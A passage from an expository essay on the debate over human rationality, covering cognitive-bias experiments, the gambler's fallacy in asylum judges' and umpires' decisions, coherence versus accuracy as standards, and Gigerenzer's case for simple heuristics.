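They also thought it mattered whether people see related questions together or only one of them. Someone who ranks "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" on the same page has a chance to notice that one group includes the other. People outside the laboratory usually don't have that chance, because they judge one scenario at a time.

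Later work on framing supports the idea that people often accept a rule but fail to notice that it applies. When the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave the same people both versions of the disease problem, most chose the same programme each time. This result is not decisive, because seeing both versions removes any hint that a speaker's choice of words might give. But other researchers have reduced framing effects without removing that hint, by giving people more time or asking them to justify their choices. It is hard to see why more thought would weaken the effect if it came entirely from sensible inferences about the speaker.

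Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget found that 12-year-olds understand that a subset cannot be larger than the whole set, and Gigerenzer complains that Tversky and Kahneman did not cite this finding. It is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's own finding, though. A child who can answer a direct question about sets may still, as an adult, not think of sets when reading about Linda.

Not every reported bias has been replicated. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman reported that people misjudge how often letters occur in different positions in a word, because some words come to mind more easily than others. Gigerenzer writes that he and two colleagues tried to repeat the study in 1998 and found no systematic effect. Each reported bias therefore has to be checked separately, even when others are well established.

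### Do abler people give the scored answer?

In 2000, Stanovich and West set out a way to check whether the answer scored as correct is right, and applied it to most of the classic problems. They argued that if the answer were wrong, more able reasoners should not favour it.

The idea goes back to 1974, when Paul Slovic and Tversky suggested that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they will accept it. Explaining a principle to people is therefore a way to test it, and the result can go against the experimenter. When Slovic and Tversky explained the arguments for and against one axiom of expected utility theory, people found the argument against it at least as convincing as the argument for it.

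Stanovich and West measured ability mainly by scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with giving the conventional answer in two experiments, one with about 180 students and one with about 530. Tasks with two figures were included in both experiments.

| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe | 0.47, 0.41 |
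| Wason's card task | 0.39 |
| Preferring a large survey to one vivid story | 0.35, 0.38 |
| Rating an argument without regard to one's own opinion | 0.36, 0.37 |
| Detecting whether two things go together | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis without changing several things at once | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision worse because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | 0.17 |

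Higher ability is associated with the conventional answer in every correlation, but it accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the strongest case and 3 per cent in the weakest. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports similar correlations, roughly 0.20 to 0.35, for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and concludes that intelligent people can still reason badly.

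The results for Linda and the card task are some evidence against the view that subjects were answering a more sensible question than the one the experimenter intended. Of 150 people who read about Linda, the 29 who obeyed the conjunction rule scored 82 SAT points higher on average than the 121 who broke it. If breaking the rule required a subtle inference about what the experimenter meant, one might expect abler people to break it more often. In one version of the card task, 17 of 214 people chose the two correct cards, and they scored 83 points higher on average than the rest. In another version, the rule to check was that beer drinkers must be over 21, which leaves little doubt about what to look for. There, 143 of 215 people succeeded, and the gap was 36 points.

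Other problems did not follow this pattern. Ability had almost no correlation with overconfidence, or with the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions. The pattern reversed on the taxicab problem, where people who relied on the witness were more able than those whose answers Stanovich and West classed as Bayesian. Explaining the argument for 0.41 also moved few people towards it. By the logic of the test, these results are evidence against 0.41. The classification may have contributed to the reversal, because it counted any answer above 0.70 as reliance on the witness, and someone who reasoned that the witness would adjust to the proportion of blue cabs could reach 0.71 by Bayes' rule.

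A similar reversal, on a version of the Harvard Medical School question, suggests that Stanovich and West's method can mislead. The question concerned a disease that affects one person in 1,000. People who said that someone with a positive test result was over 90 per cent likely to be ill were more able than those who said under 10 per cent, although the right answer is 2 per cent. Stanovich and West suspected that many of those who gave low answers had not used Bayesian reasoning, because this group made the least use of statistics on other problems.

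Critics can also reply that the correlations measure skill at taking tests. A student who does well on the SAT has learned to ignore everyday knowledge and work out what the examiner wants, and the same skill would help with the Linda problem. If so, the correlation shows which answer the experimenter intended, but not which habit of thought works better elsewhere. This objection is reasonable, though some critics had earlier accepted intelligence as a relevant measure. In 1971 the psychologist Wetherick, who defended the usual choice of cards in the selection task, wrote that the task would be worth investigating if the people who solved it proved more intelligent. Stanovich and West later found that they were.

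### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Errors that professionals make in their ordinary work do not raise questions about test-taking. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of people who make one yes-or-no decision after another. If the cases arrive in random order, one decision should not affect the next. But someone who expects streaks to end will tend to say no after saying yes.

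The stakes were highest in US asylum courts, where a judge who denies asylum may send the applicant back to imprisonment, torture or death. Chen and colleagues analysed 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges normally heard them in the order they were filed.

The loan officers in the experiment came from Indian banks and had ten years' experience on average. But they judged old applications, six at a time, and knew that their decisions would not affect any real loan.

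The umpires worked in Major League Baseball. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire should call it a strike if it passed through a defined zone over home plate, and a ball if it did not. A tracking system had recorded the paths of about 1.5 million such pitches, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches that went to the same place.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less likely people were to say yes (grant asylum, approve a loan or call a strike) after saying yes than after saying no. The last row compares calls after two strikes in a row with calls after two balls in a row.

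| Group | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All asylum judges | 0.5 |
| Judges who grant 20 to 80 per cent of similar cases | 1.1 |
| The same judges, when both cases were on the same day and of the same type | 3.3 |
| Loan officers with flat pay | 8 |
| Loan officers with flat pay who approve 30 to 70 per cent of loans | 23 |
| Umpires | 0.9 |
| Umpires, after two calls in the same direction with no other pitch in between | 2.1 |

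The effects for judges and umpires are small. Chen and colleagues estimate how many decisions they change as follows:

share of decisions changed = 2 × effect × share of yeses × share of noes

The judges granted 29 per cent of applications, so the share of decisions changed across the whole sample was 2 × 0.005 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.2 per cent (roughly 300 of 150,357). In the group with the 3.3-point effect, the share was 1.6 per cent. Umpires called 30 per cent of these pitches strikes, which implies about one changed call every two games.

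The loan officers' results are more dramatic but less convincing. With flat pay, they earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for rejecting one, so they had no financial reason to be accurate. When the pay rewarded accuracy, the effect mostly disappeared, though it was still 5 points among officers with moderate approval rates.

The experiment also gave the officers some reason to expect reversals. The researchers had told them that the files came at random from a large pool, but 85 per cent of the sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. In such a session, the next loan had a 60 per cent chance of being good if the last one was good, and an 80 per cent chance if the last one was bad. However, the officers approved 62 per cent of bad loans as well as 78 per cent of good ones, so the next loan was only about 4 percentage points less likely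 to be good after an approval than after a rejection. Chen and colleagues doubt that the officers noticed the pattern, because those with the most to gain from using it showed the smallest effect.

Chen and colleagues considered other explanations. Judges might have been following a private quota, but the most recent decision still mattered when the number of recent approvals was the same. Umpires might have been making up for a doubtful call, but the effect was at least as strong after calls that were obviously correct. An official might also alternate to look fair to people who believe in the fallacy, though this would not explain the loan officers' behaviour, because nobody else saw the order of their decisions. The researchers could not rule out contrast effects, in which an average case looks worse because the one before it was excellent. The data therefore show that the order of cases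 affects decisions, but not exactly what the decision-makers were thinking.

These results are harder for the ecological defence to explain than answers to a questionnaire. No experimenter chose the asylum cases or the pitches to be deceptive, and the wording of a question cannot explain the errors. The umpires in the study had typically called thousands of pitches, and the rules of baseball define the right answer. One partial defence is that experience teaches little without feedback. Umpires do not learn immediately whether each call was right, and a judge may never find out whether a refused applicant was in danger. More experienced judges did show a smaller effect, but they may have become better at assessing cases without learning anything about streaks.

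### The Bayesian umpire

Umpires have a better defence for another of their habits. A fourth ball lets a batter walk to first base, and a third strike puts him out. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, found that umpires call fewer strikes when the batter already has two strikes, and more when he has three balls. With two strikes, the chance of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points near the corners of the zone.

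Guy Molyneux, writing for Baseball Prospectus, explains this pattern in umpires' calls as good guessing, although it looks like sympathy for whoever is losing. With two strikes, pitchers usually throw outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so a pitch that the batter leaves alone is probably a ball. Suppose that what the umpire saw is twice as likely if the pitch was a strike as if it was a ball. If half of the pitches that batters leave alone are strikes, the posterior odds of a strike are 2 to 1 and he should call a strike. If only a quarter are, the odds are 2 to 3 and he should call a ball.

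Gelman (2017), in *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*, quotes a paper in which Green and Daniels conclude that umpires combine accurate expectations with what they see in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Green says that using the count of balls and strikes makes umpires more accurate but also changes the zone they enforce, although they are instructed to consider only where the pitch went. Observers will therefore approve of the habit if they score umpires by total mistakes, but not if they want the same pitch to receive the same call every time.

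The same argument cannot justify the effect of the previous call. Chen and colleagues found that pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a strike after a called strike, so a good Bayesian would lean towards calling another strike, but umpires lean the other way. Umpires may also misuse correct expectations. Kapons and Kelly (2022), in *Biased Inference due to Prior Beliefs*, report that umpires, stock analysts and professional economic forecasters interpret new evidence in favour of what they already believe. Bayes' rule combines a prior with the evidence once, and does not allow the prior to change how the evidence is interpreted as well.

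### What incoherence costs

Many laboratory problems test whether people's beliefs and choices are coherent, meaning that they do not contradict one another. The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent people can lose money without limit. Suppose someone prefers a red bicycle to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay €5 for each improvement. After three swaps, the person has the original bicycle back and is €15 poorer.

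In 2016 Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched more than a thousand articles and found no evidence that incoherence itself does material harm. This is weak evidence that there is no harm, because framing experiments typically record people's choices but not the consequences. Few traders try to exploit people with circular preferences, and anyone who repeatedly paid to get the same item back would presumably notice. The result counts more heavily against the assumption that the harm is large. Gigerenzer mentions a 2010 Deutsche Bank Research article that suggested 17 cognitive biases as causes of the financial crisis. In 2017 Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over illegal conduct and irresponsible lending.

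Coherent beliefs can also be badly wrong. A driver who is certain that every fuel pump is about to fail may be consistent and still waste a lot of money at the garage. Another driver, whose probabilities for a pump failing and not failing add up to 103 per cent, may lose almost nothing. The asylum judges' apparent mistake was a false expectation about sequences, which need not contradict their other beliefs, so their case is compatible with what Arkes and his colleagues found. It also matters who is harmed by an error. The judges receive a fixed salary and no bonuses, so the applicants bear the consequences.

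In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff combined seven kinds of decision problem into a measure of decision competence. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives of the sort that poor decisions can cause. The link remained after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background.

This is some evidence that the problems measure something useful, but it does not contradict the finding about incoherence. The seven kinds of problem included tests of calibration and of the ability to follow a stated decision rule, as well as resistance to framing and consistency in judging risks, so a high score is not purely a sign of coherence. The participants also reported the bad outcomes themselves, and someone in a financial crisis may do badly on a test because of the crisis. To find out whether incoherence causes harm, researchers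 would have to train randomly chosen people to be more consistent, without teaching them anything else useful, and then follow their health and finances for years.

### Adapted to which environment?

A defender of the judges could still argue that expecting streaks to end is a good habit in other settings. Someone who has already picked ten ripe berries from a bush is less likely to find another there, and people gathered food for far longer than they have run courts. Psychologists call this a mismatch explanation, meaning that a tendency that served people well in one environment causes errors in another.

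Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, show why one should be careful with such explanations. A woman walking through a forest sees something long, dark and thin that could be a snake or a stick. She should tread carefully if

P(snake) × cost of a bite > P(stick) × cost of treading carefully

If a snake bite is 100 times as bad as a detour, it is worth walking around an object whenever the chance that it is a snake is above about 1 per cent. A walker can correctly believe that the object is almost certainly a stick and still avoid it, so her caution does not show that evolution has distorted her beliefs. Her beliefs would be distorted if she saw snakes where the evidence did not justify them because missing one was so dangerous for her ancestors.

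Efferson and colleagues modelled people who misread some evidence as a sign of danger and also watch what others do. Unless the misreading was strong, beliefs often still moved towards the truth. In a related experiment, they tried to activate a supposed evolved tendency to see hidden agents behind events. The attempt had no detectable effect on people's choices, but the actual costs of the errors did. This suggests that researchers should check the present costs of an error before explaining it by our evolutionary past, although one failed attempt to trigger a bias does not show that the bias doesn't exist.

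A mismatch can also arise within one lifetime. A child whose parents often break promises may be wise to eat the marshmallow at once. If she is still as distrustful at 30, she may refuse a pension plan that would have paid her reliably. The marshmallow experiment cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers created the distrust a few minutes before the test.

Whatever a habit's origin, anyone who calls it adaptive has to say in which environment. Trusting a positive test may suit a doctor whose patients have symptoms, but it is a serious error when screening people without symptoms for a rare disease. A gambler who expects red after a run of black may be following a rule that works for picking berries or drawing cards from a deck, where each one taken leaves fewer of its kind, but past spins of a fair roulette wheel don't change the odds of the next. The judges' habit is an error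 even by the standard of ecological rationality, because they use it in court, where one applicant's success does not weaken the next applicant's case.

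## Which standard of rationality applies

Whether the asylum judges were irrational depends on the standard, because their expectation about streaks was false but may have been consistent with everything else they believed. Coherence requires a person's beliefs and preferences to fit one another, as logic, probability theory and expected utility theory prescribe. Correspondence requires judgements to succeed in the world, for instance by being accurate. The questions about German cities tested correspondence, whereas the Linda problem tests coherence, since answers to it can't be checked against Linda's actual job.

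### Coherent but wrong

A weather forecaster can meet the standard of coherence but fail that of accuracy, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, Anna forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain and a 20 per cent chance of a dry day every morning. Ben forecasts 30 per cent for rain and 75 per cent for a dry day. Anna's probabilities are coherent but far from the truth, while Ben's are nearly right but add up to 105 per cent. The penalty for each day's forecast is the sum of the squared gaps between the two stated probabilities and what happened (1 for the weather that came, 0 for the weather that did not). Anna's penalty averages 0.92 a day and Ben's 0.42.

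If Ben lowered both figures by 2.5 points, his penalty would fall by about 0.001 every day, whether or not it rained. With this kind of penalty, any incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty whatever happens. This is a real argument for coherence, though the gain can be tiny.

Nathan Berg and his colleagues found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy when they questioned 133 economists about screening for prostate cancer. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) reports that the economists whose beliefs obeyed Bayes' rule held no more true beliefs than the others, and that the most consistent economist held the most false ones. This is only one study of one medical test. Its result is also what one would expect if the economists started from wrong figures, because a person can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong estimate of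 how common a disease is.

Correspondence also has more than one meaning, because a habit can be useful without producing true beliefs. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided the flavour, even if the radiation had come hours after the meal. If this amounts to a belief that the food caused the illness, the belief was false. Stich suspects that it would usually be false in the wild too, since most illnesses probably have other causes. But a rat loses little by avoiding harmless food and may die from eating poison. Ecological rationality is about success, so its supporters have to say whether success means true beliefs or good results.

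### Cohen's argument that people must be rational

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He began by asking what makes a rule of reasoning correct. A proof of the rule would have to rely on other rules, and observing how people reason does not show how they should reason. He concluded that rules get their authority from people's intuitions about which inferences are good.

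The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a method for this, which John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium (*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, 2024). People give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and give up an intuition if it conflicts with a rule they are unwilling to abandon. They continue until their rules and intuitions agree.

Cohen then compared psychology with linguistics. A linguist works out the grammar of English from the sentences that English speakers accept, and does not conclude that they are generally wrong about English, though they may garble a sentence when tired. Cohen argued that a psychologist likewise has to use people's intuitions about inferences to work out their underlying ability to reason. Stein's *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* summarises the conclusion that the norms and the ability cannot diverge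 if the same intuitions determine both.

Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers. He attributed some to illusions that interfere with a sound ability, and others to a lack of mathematical education. In the remaining cases, he thought the experimenter had chosen the wrong norm or misapplied the right one.

Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's article in 1981 with 29 commentaries, including Kahneman's, which contained his joke about defence lawyers. Some commentators called Cohen's quarrel unnecessary. According to Gigerenzer, Cohen replied that people who accuse others of fallacies cannot complain when they face the same accusation.

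Reflection does not always lead people to the norm, which is a difficulty for Cohen. Stich describes a version of the card task in which a mask hid half of each card. People had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Some chose only the card with a visible circle on the left. The experimenters then removed the mask from another card, which had a circle on the left and none on the right. Many people agreed that this card made the rule false, yet still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

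It is also unclear whose intuitions count. In 1980 Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people accept the gambler's fallacy on reflection, and that a nineteenth-century logic textbook had taught it. If the norm for each person is whatever they accept after reflection, the fallacy is a correct rule for those people. If the norm is what experts accept, ordinary people may fall short of it, and experiments can show that they do.

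Finally, Cohen's conclusion is compatible with almost any amount of error, because he can attribute every mistake to something that interfered with a sound ability. An applicant who is wrongly refused asylum is no better off if the judge's underlying ability was sound. Cohen was right, though, that an experimenter's norm needs justifying, and that people's considered judgements can help justify it. Slovic and Tversky relied on the same idea when they explained an axiom to people and asked whether they accepted it.

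### Where nobody can calculate the best answer

Gigerenzer argues instead that the classical norms apply to fewer situations than psychologists and economists have supposed. He does not claim that people must obey these norms. He takes this limit from Savage, who developed his theory of expected utility for small worlds, where one can list every state that might occur and every consequence of each act. The table gives Gigerenzer's terms for situations inside and outside small worlds.

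| Situation | What the person lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Nothing | Roulette |
| Ambiguity | The probabilities | A slot machine with undisclosed odds |
| Uncertainty | A full list of states or consequences | Launching a new product |
| Intractability | Any feasible way to calculate the best act | Chess |

Savage himself thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life by considering every possible policy in advance. He wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess this way. A chess player knows all the rules, but there are about 10^120 possible games. Someone planning a picnic cannot list everything that might go wrong.

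Economists have often treated uncertainty as if only the probabilities were missing. Milton Friedman, for example, proposed treating people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Gigerenzer replies that this does not help with events nobody has conceived of. A company can set aside 5 per cent for "something we haven't thought of", but it cannot work out what it would cost or how to prepare for it.

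His case for intractability is weaker in places, because a huge number of options does not by itself make the best one impossible to find. He gives the example of a politician who wants the shortest route through 50 American cities and has about 3 × 10^62 routes to choose from. No computer could check them all, but there are methods that can find the shortest route through thousands of cities, and prove that it is the shortest, while checking only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

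The argument also does little to change the scores in the classic experiments. A bag of poker chips is a small world, and so is the taxicab problem once someone has filled in the missing assumptions. People can apply the conjunction rule to the Linda problem without foreseeing the future. But the argument does challenge using those scores to judge how people run a business or choose a career.

### How a simpler rule can predict better

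If nobody can calculate the best answer, one can still compare methods by how well they predict. Gigerenzer's case for simple rules rests on a standard result in statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

The error here is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method had learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

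Suppose a café sells an average of 110 ice creams a day in summer, with a standard deviation of 30. The new owner does not know this. She can predict tomorrow's sales from her average daily sales so far, or she can always predict 100, the typical figure for cafés in the area.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 100 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Average of 4 days | 0 | 225 | 900 | 1,125 |
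| Average of 16 days | 0 | 56 | 900 | 956 |

After four days, the owner does better to ignore her sales figures and use the fixed answer, even though it is wrong on average. After 16 days, she should use the figures. A complex statistical model has many quantities to estimate, so it usually needs far more data before its lower bias makes up for its higher variance.

Take-the-best is a simple rule of this kind. It chooses between options using only the most valid cue that distinguishes them, as in Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory of how people compare German cities. Regression instead gives each cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. If four cues have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last three add up to only 7/8, so they cannot outweigh the first. The two methods then always choose the same option, provided they rank the cues in the same order.

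Özgür Şimşek looked for conditions that guarantee such agreement in 51 real data sets, on subjects from biology to business. In half of the data sets, the conditions held for at least 90 per cent of the comparisons. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, treat this result as an important part of the explanation for why simple rules succeed. It shows that take-the-best often loses no accuracy, but not that it is more accurate, because any difference in accuracy has to come from the remaining comparisons.

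Simple rules have sometimes predicted more accurately than regression in direct comparisons. In a 1997 study by Lee Green and David Mehr, a few yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order did better than logistic regression at predicting heart disease. A doctor using their rule first checks the patient's electrocardiogram for one particular change and sends anyone who has it to the coronary care unit without considering anything else. The rule has an advantage in a new hospital, where the regression's exact weights, estimated at the old one, may no longer be right.

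*How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) reports a more extensive test, which compared splitting money equally among the available investment funds with 14 methods designed to find the best split. Each of the 14 had ten years of data to learn from. Over seven investment problems, the equal split came first on one measure of risk-adjusted returns but only fifth on another, the Sharpe ratio. None of the other methods consistently earned better returns. With 50 funds, the best-known of the 14 would need about 500 years of data to overtake the equal split. However, the equal split does not tell an investor which funds to consider, so someone who chooses 50 bad ones will still do badly.

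### Attempts to end the rationality wars

Some philosophers doubt that the two sides disagree much. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, separate each side's core claims from its rhetoric. Tversky and Kahneman's side claims that people break the norms on many problems, often because they use heuristics. The other side, in which they include Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, claims that people follow the norms on many problems, often because natural selection has equipped them to. Both claims can be true, and the conflict comes from exaggerations, such as saying that people have only faulty heuristics or that there is no reason to worry about human rationality.

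Samuels and colleagues compared the two sides on four standards: the rules of logic and probability, accuracy with the information people meet today, accuracy with the information their minds evolved to handle, and the best performance possible given the mind's limits. They found no real dispute on any of them. On the third, their reason is that the heuristics and biases programme makes no claims about it, so the lack of dispute there doesn't quite amount to agreement.

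The best argument from Gigerenzer's critics concerns natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that this format improves people's reasoning, and they measure the improvement by Bayes' rule. Faultless reasoning can't be improved, so they must accept that people make mistakes with percentages.

Samuels and colleagues make a similar argument against Gigerenzer's claim that a probability for a single event is meaningless. If it were meaningless, the right response to "How likely is it that Linda is a bank teller?" would be "Huh?", and anyone who gave a number would still be making a mistake.

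In his 2024 account of the dispute, Gigerenzer argues that the two sides disagreed about what rationality is, and that those who thought the question was whether the glass of rationality is half full or half empty missed the point. Researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can measure how often people make one.

He is right that the number of errors depends on the norm. For example, whether 0.71 is a correct answer to the taxicab problem depends on what one assumes about the witness. But he is unfair to Samuels and colleagues, who did not think the number of errors was all that remained to argue about. The real disagreements they list include whether probability theory gives a single correct answer to problems such as the one about engineers and lawyers, what probability means, and whether terms like "representativeness" are precise enough to explain anything. Their peace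 proposal works for problems on which both sides accept the norm, such as the mammography problem, but leaves the others unsettled.

### Do the classical norms survive?

In *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay accept the findings about simple rules but not the conclusion that classical norms have failed. Researchers use statistics to show that a heuristic is accurate, and they also need statistics to explain why it works with small samples but is outperformed with large ones. The equation for prediction error is part of the same statistical theory that the success of simple rules is supposed to discredit.

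Boudry and colleagues compare natural selection to an engineer who builds robots for a distant planet. If she knows the planet well, she may give the robots a few crude rules and no ability to calculate. Their success would not refute probability theory, because she used it to choose the rules.

They also think that some supposed violations of the norms don't violate them. Gigerenzer has cited animals that flee erratically as an example of useful incoherence. But a footballer taking a penalty also has good reason to be unpredictable, and being unpredictable is consistent with expected utility theory.

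The café owner's choice supports their view. Ignoring information can be more accurate than using it poorly, but not more accurate than using it optimally. A Bayesian would combine her own sales with the local figure. If average sales vary between cafés in the area with a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate after four days gives a weight of 0.31 to her own average and 0.69 to the local figure of 100. Measured against each café's true average, the squared error of this estimate averages 69, compared with 100 for always saying 100 and 225 for using only her own sales.

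But to calculate those weights, the owner has to know how much cafés differ, and Gigerenzer argues that people often lack such knowledge. He and Sturm say they judge heuristics by ordinary goals such as making correct predictions, and he accepts that Bayes' rule is likely to work well in a stable world. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if one separates the standard for judging a method from the method a person should use. For example, probability theory can explain why an equal split did well even if investors should not try to apply the theory themselves.

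### Finding the right rule

A simple rule is useful only when someone applies it in a situation that suits it. Gigerenzer proposes that evolution and learning have given people an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics and some way of choosing among them. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) asked how hard it would be to acquire such a toolbox.

In Rich and colleagues' model, an environment is a list of situations. Each situation has cues that are present or absent, and some actions that would be satisfactory. A toolbox contains several heuristics and a rule that uses the cues to select one of them. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action, so a toolbox that works in two out of four scores 0.5. With 40 possible cues and 10 actions, they count about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes.

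They prove that finding a toolbox that reaches a given score is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If there is no such method, as most computer scientists believe, neither evolution nor learning can reliably find a good toolbox in every environment within a reasonable time. This holds even if the required score is low, a good toolbox is certain to exist, or the environment changes by only one small step at a time.

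Rich and colleagues conclude only that the theory does not yet explain how people could have acquired a toolbox, not that people lack one. We can also infer little about any particular environment from a proof about every possible one. Learning might work well in the environments people actually live in if these have a helpful structure, just as some methods find the shortest route through thousands of cities. But someone would have to identify that structure. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have rejected some Bayesian models of the mind because the models require NP-hard calculations, and a Bayesian could likewise appeal to helpful structure in reply.
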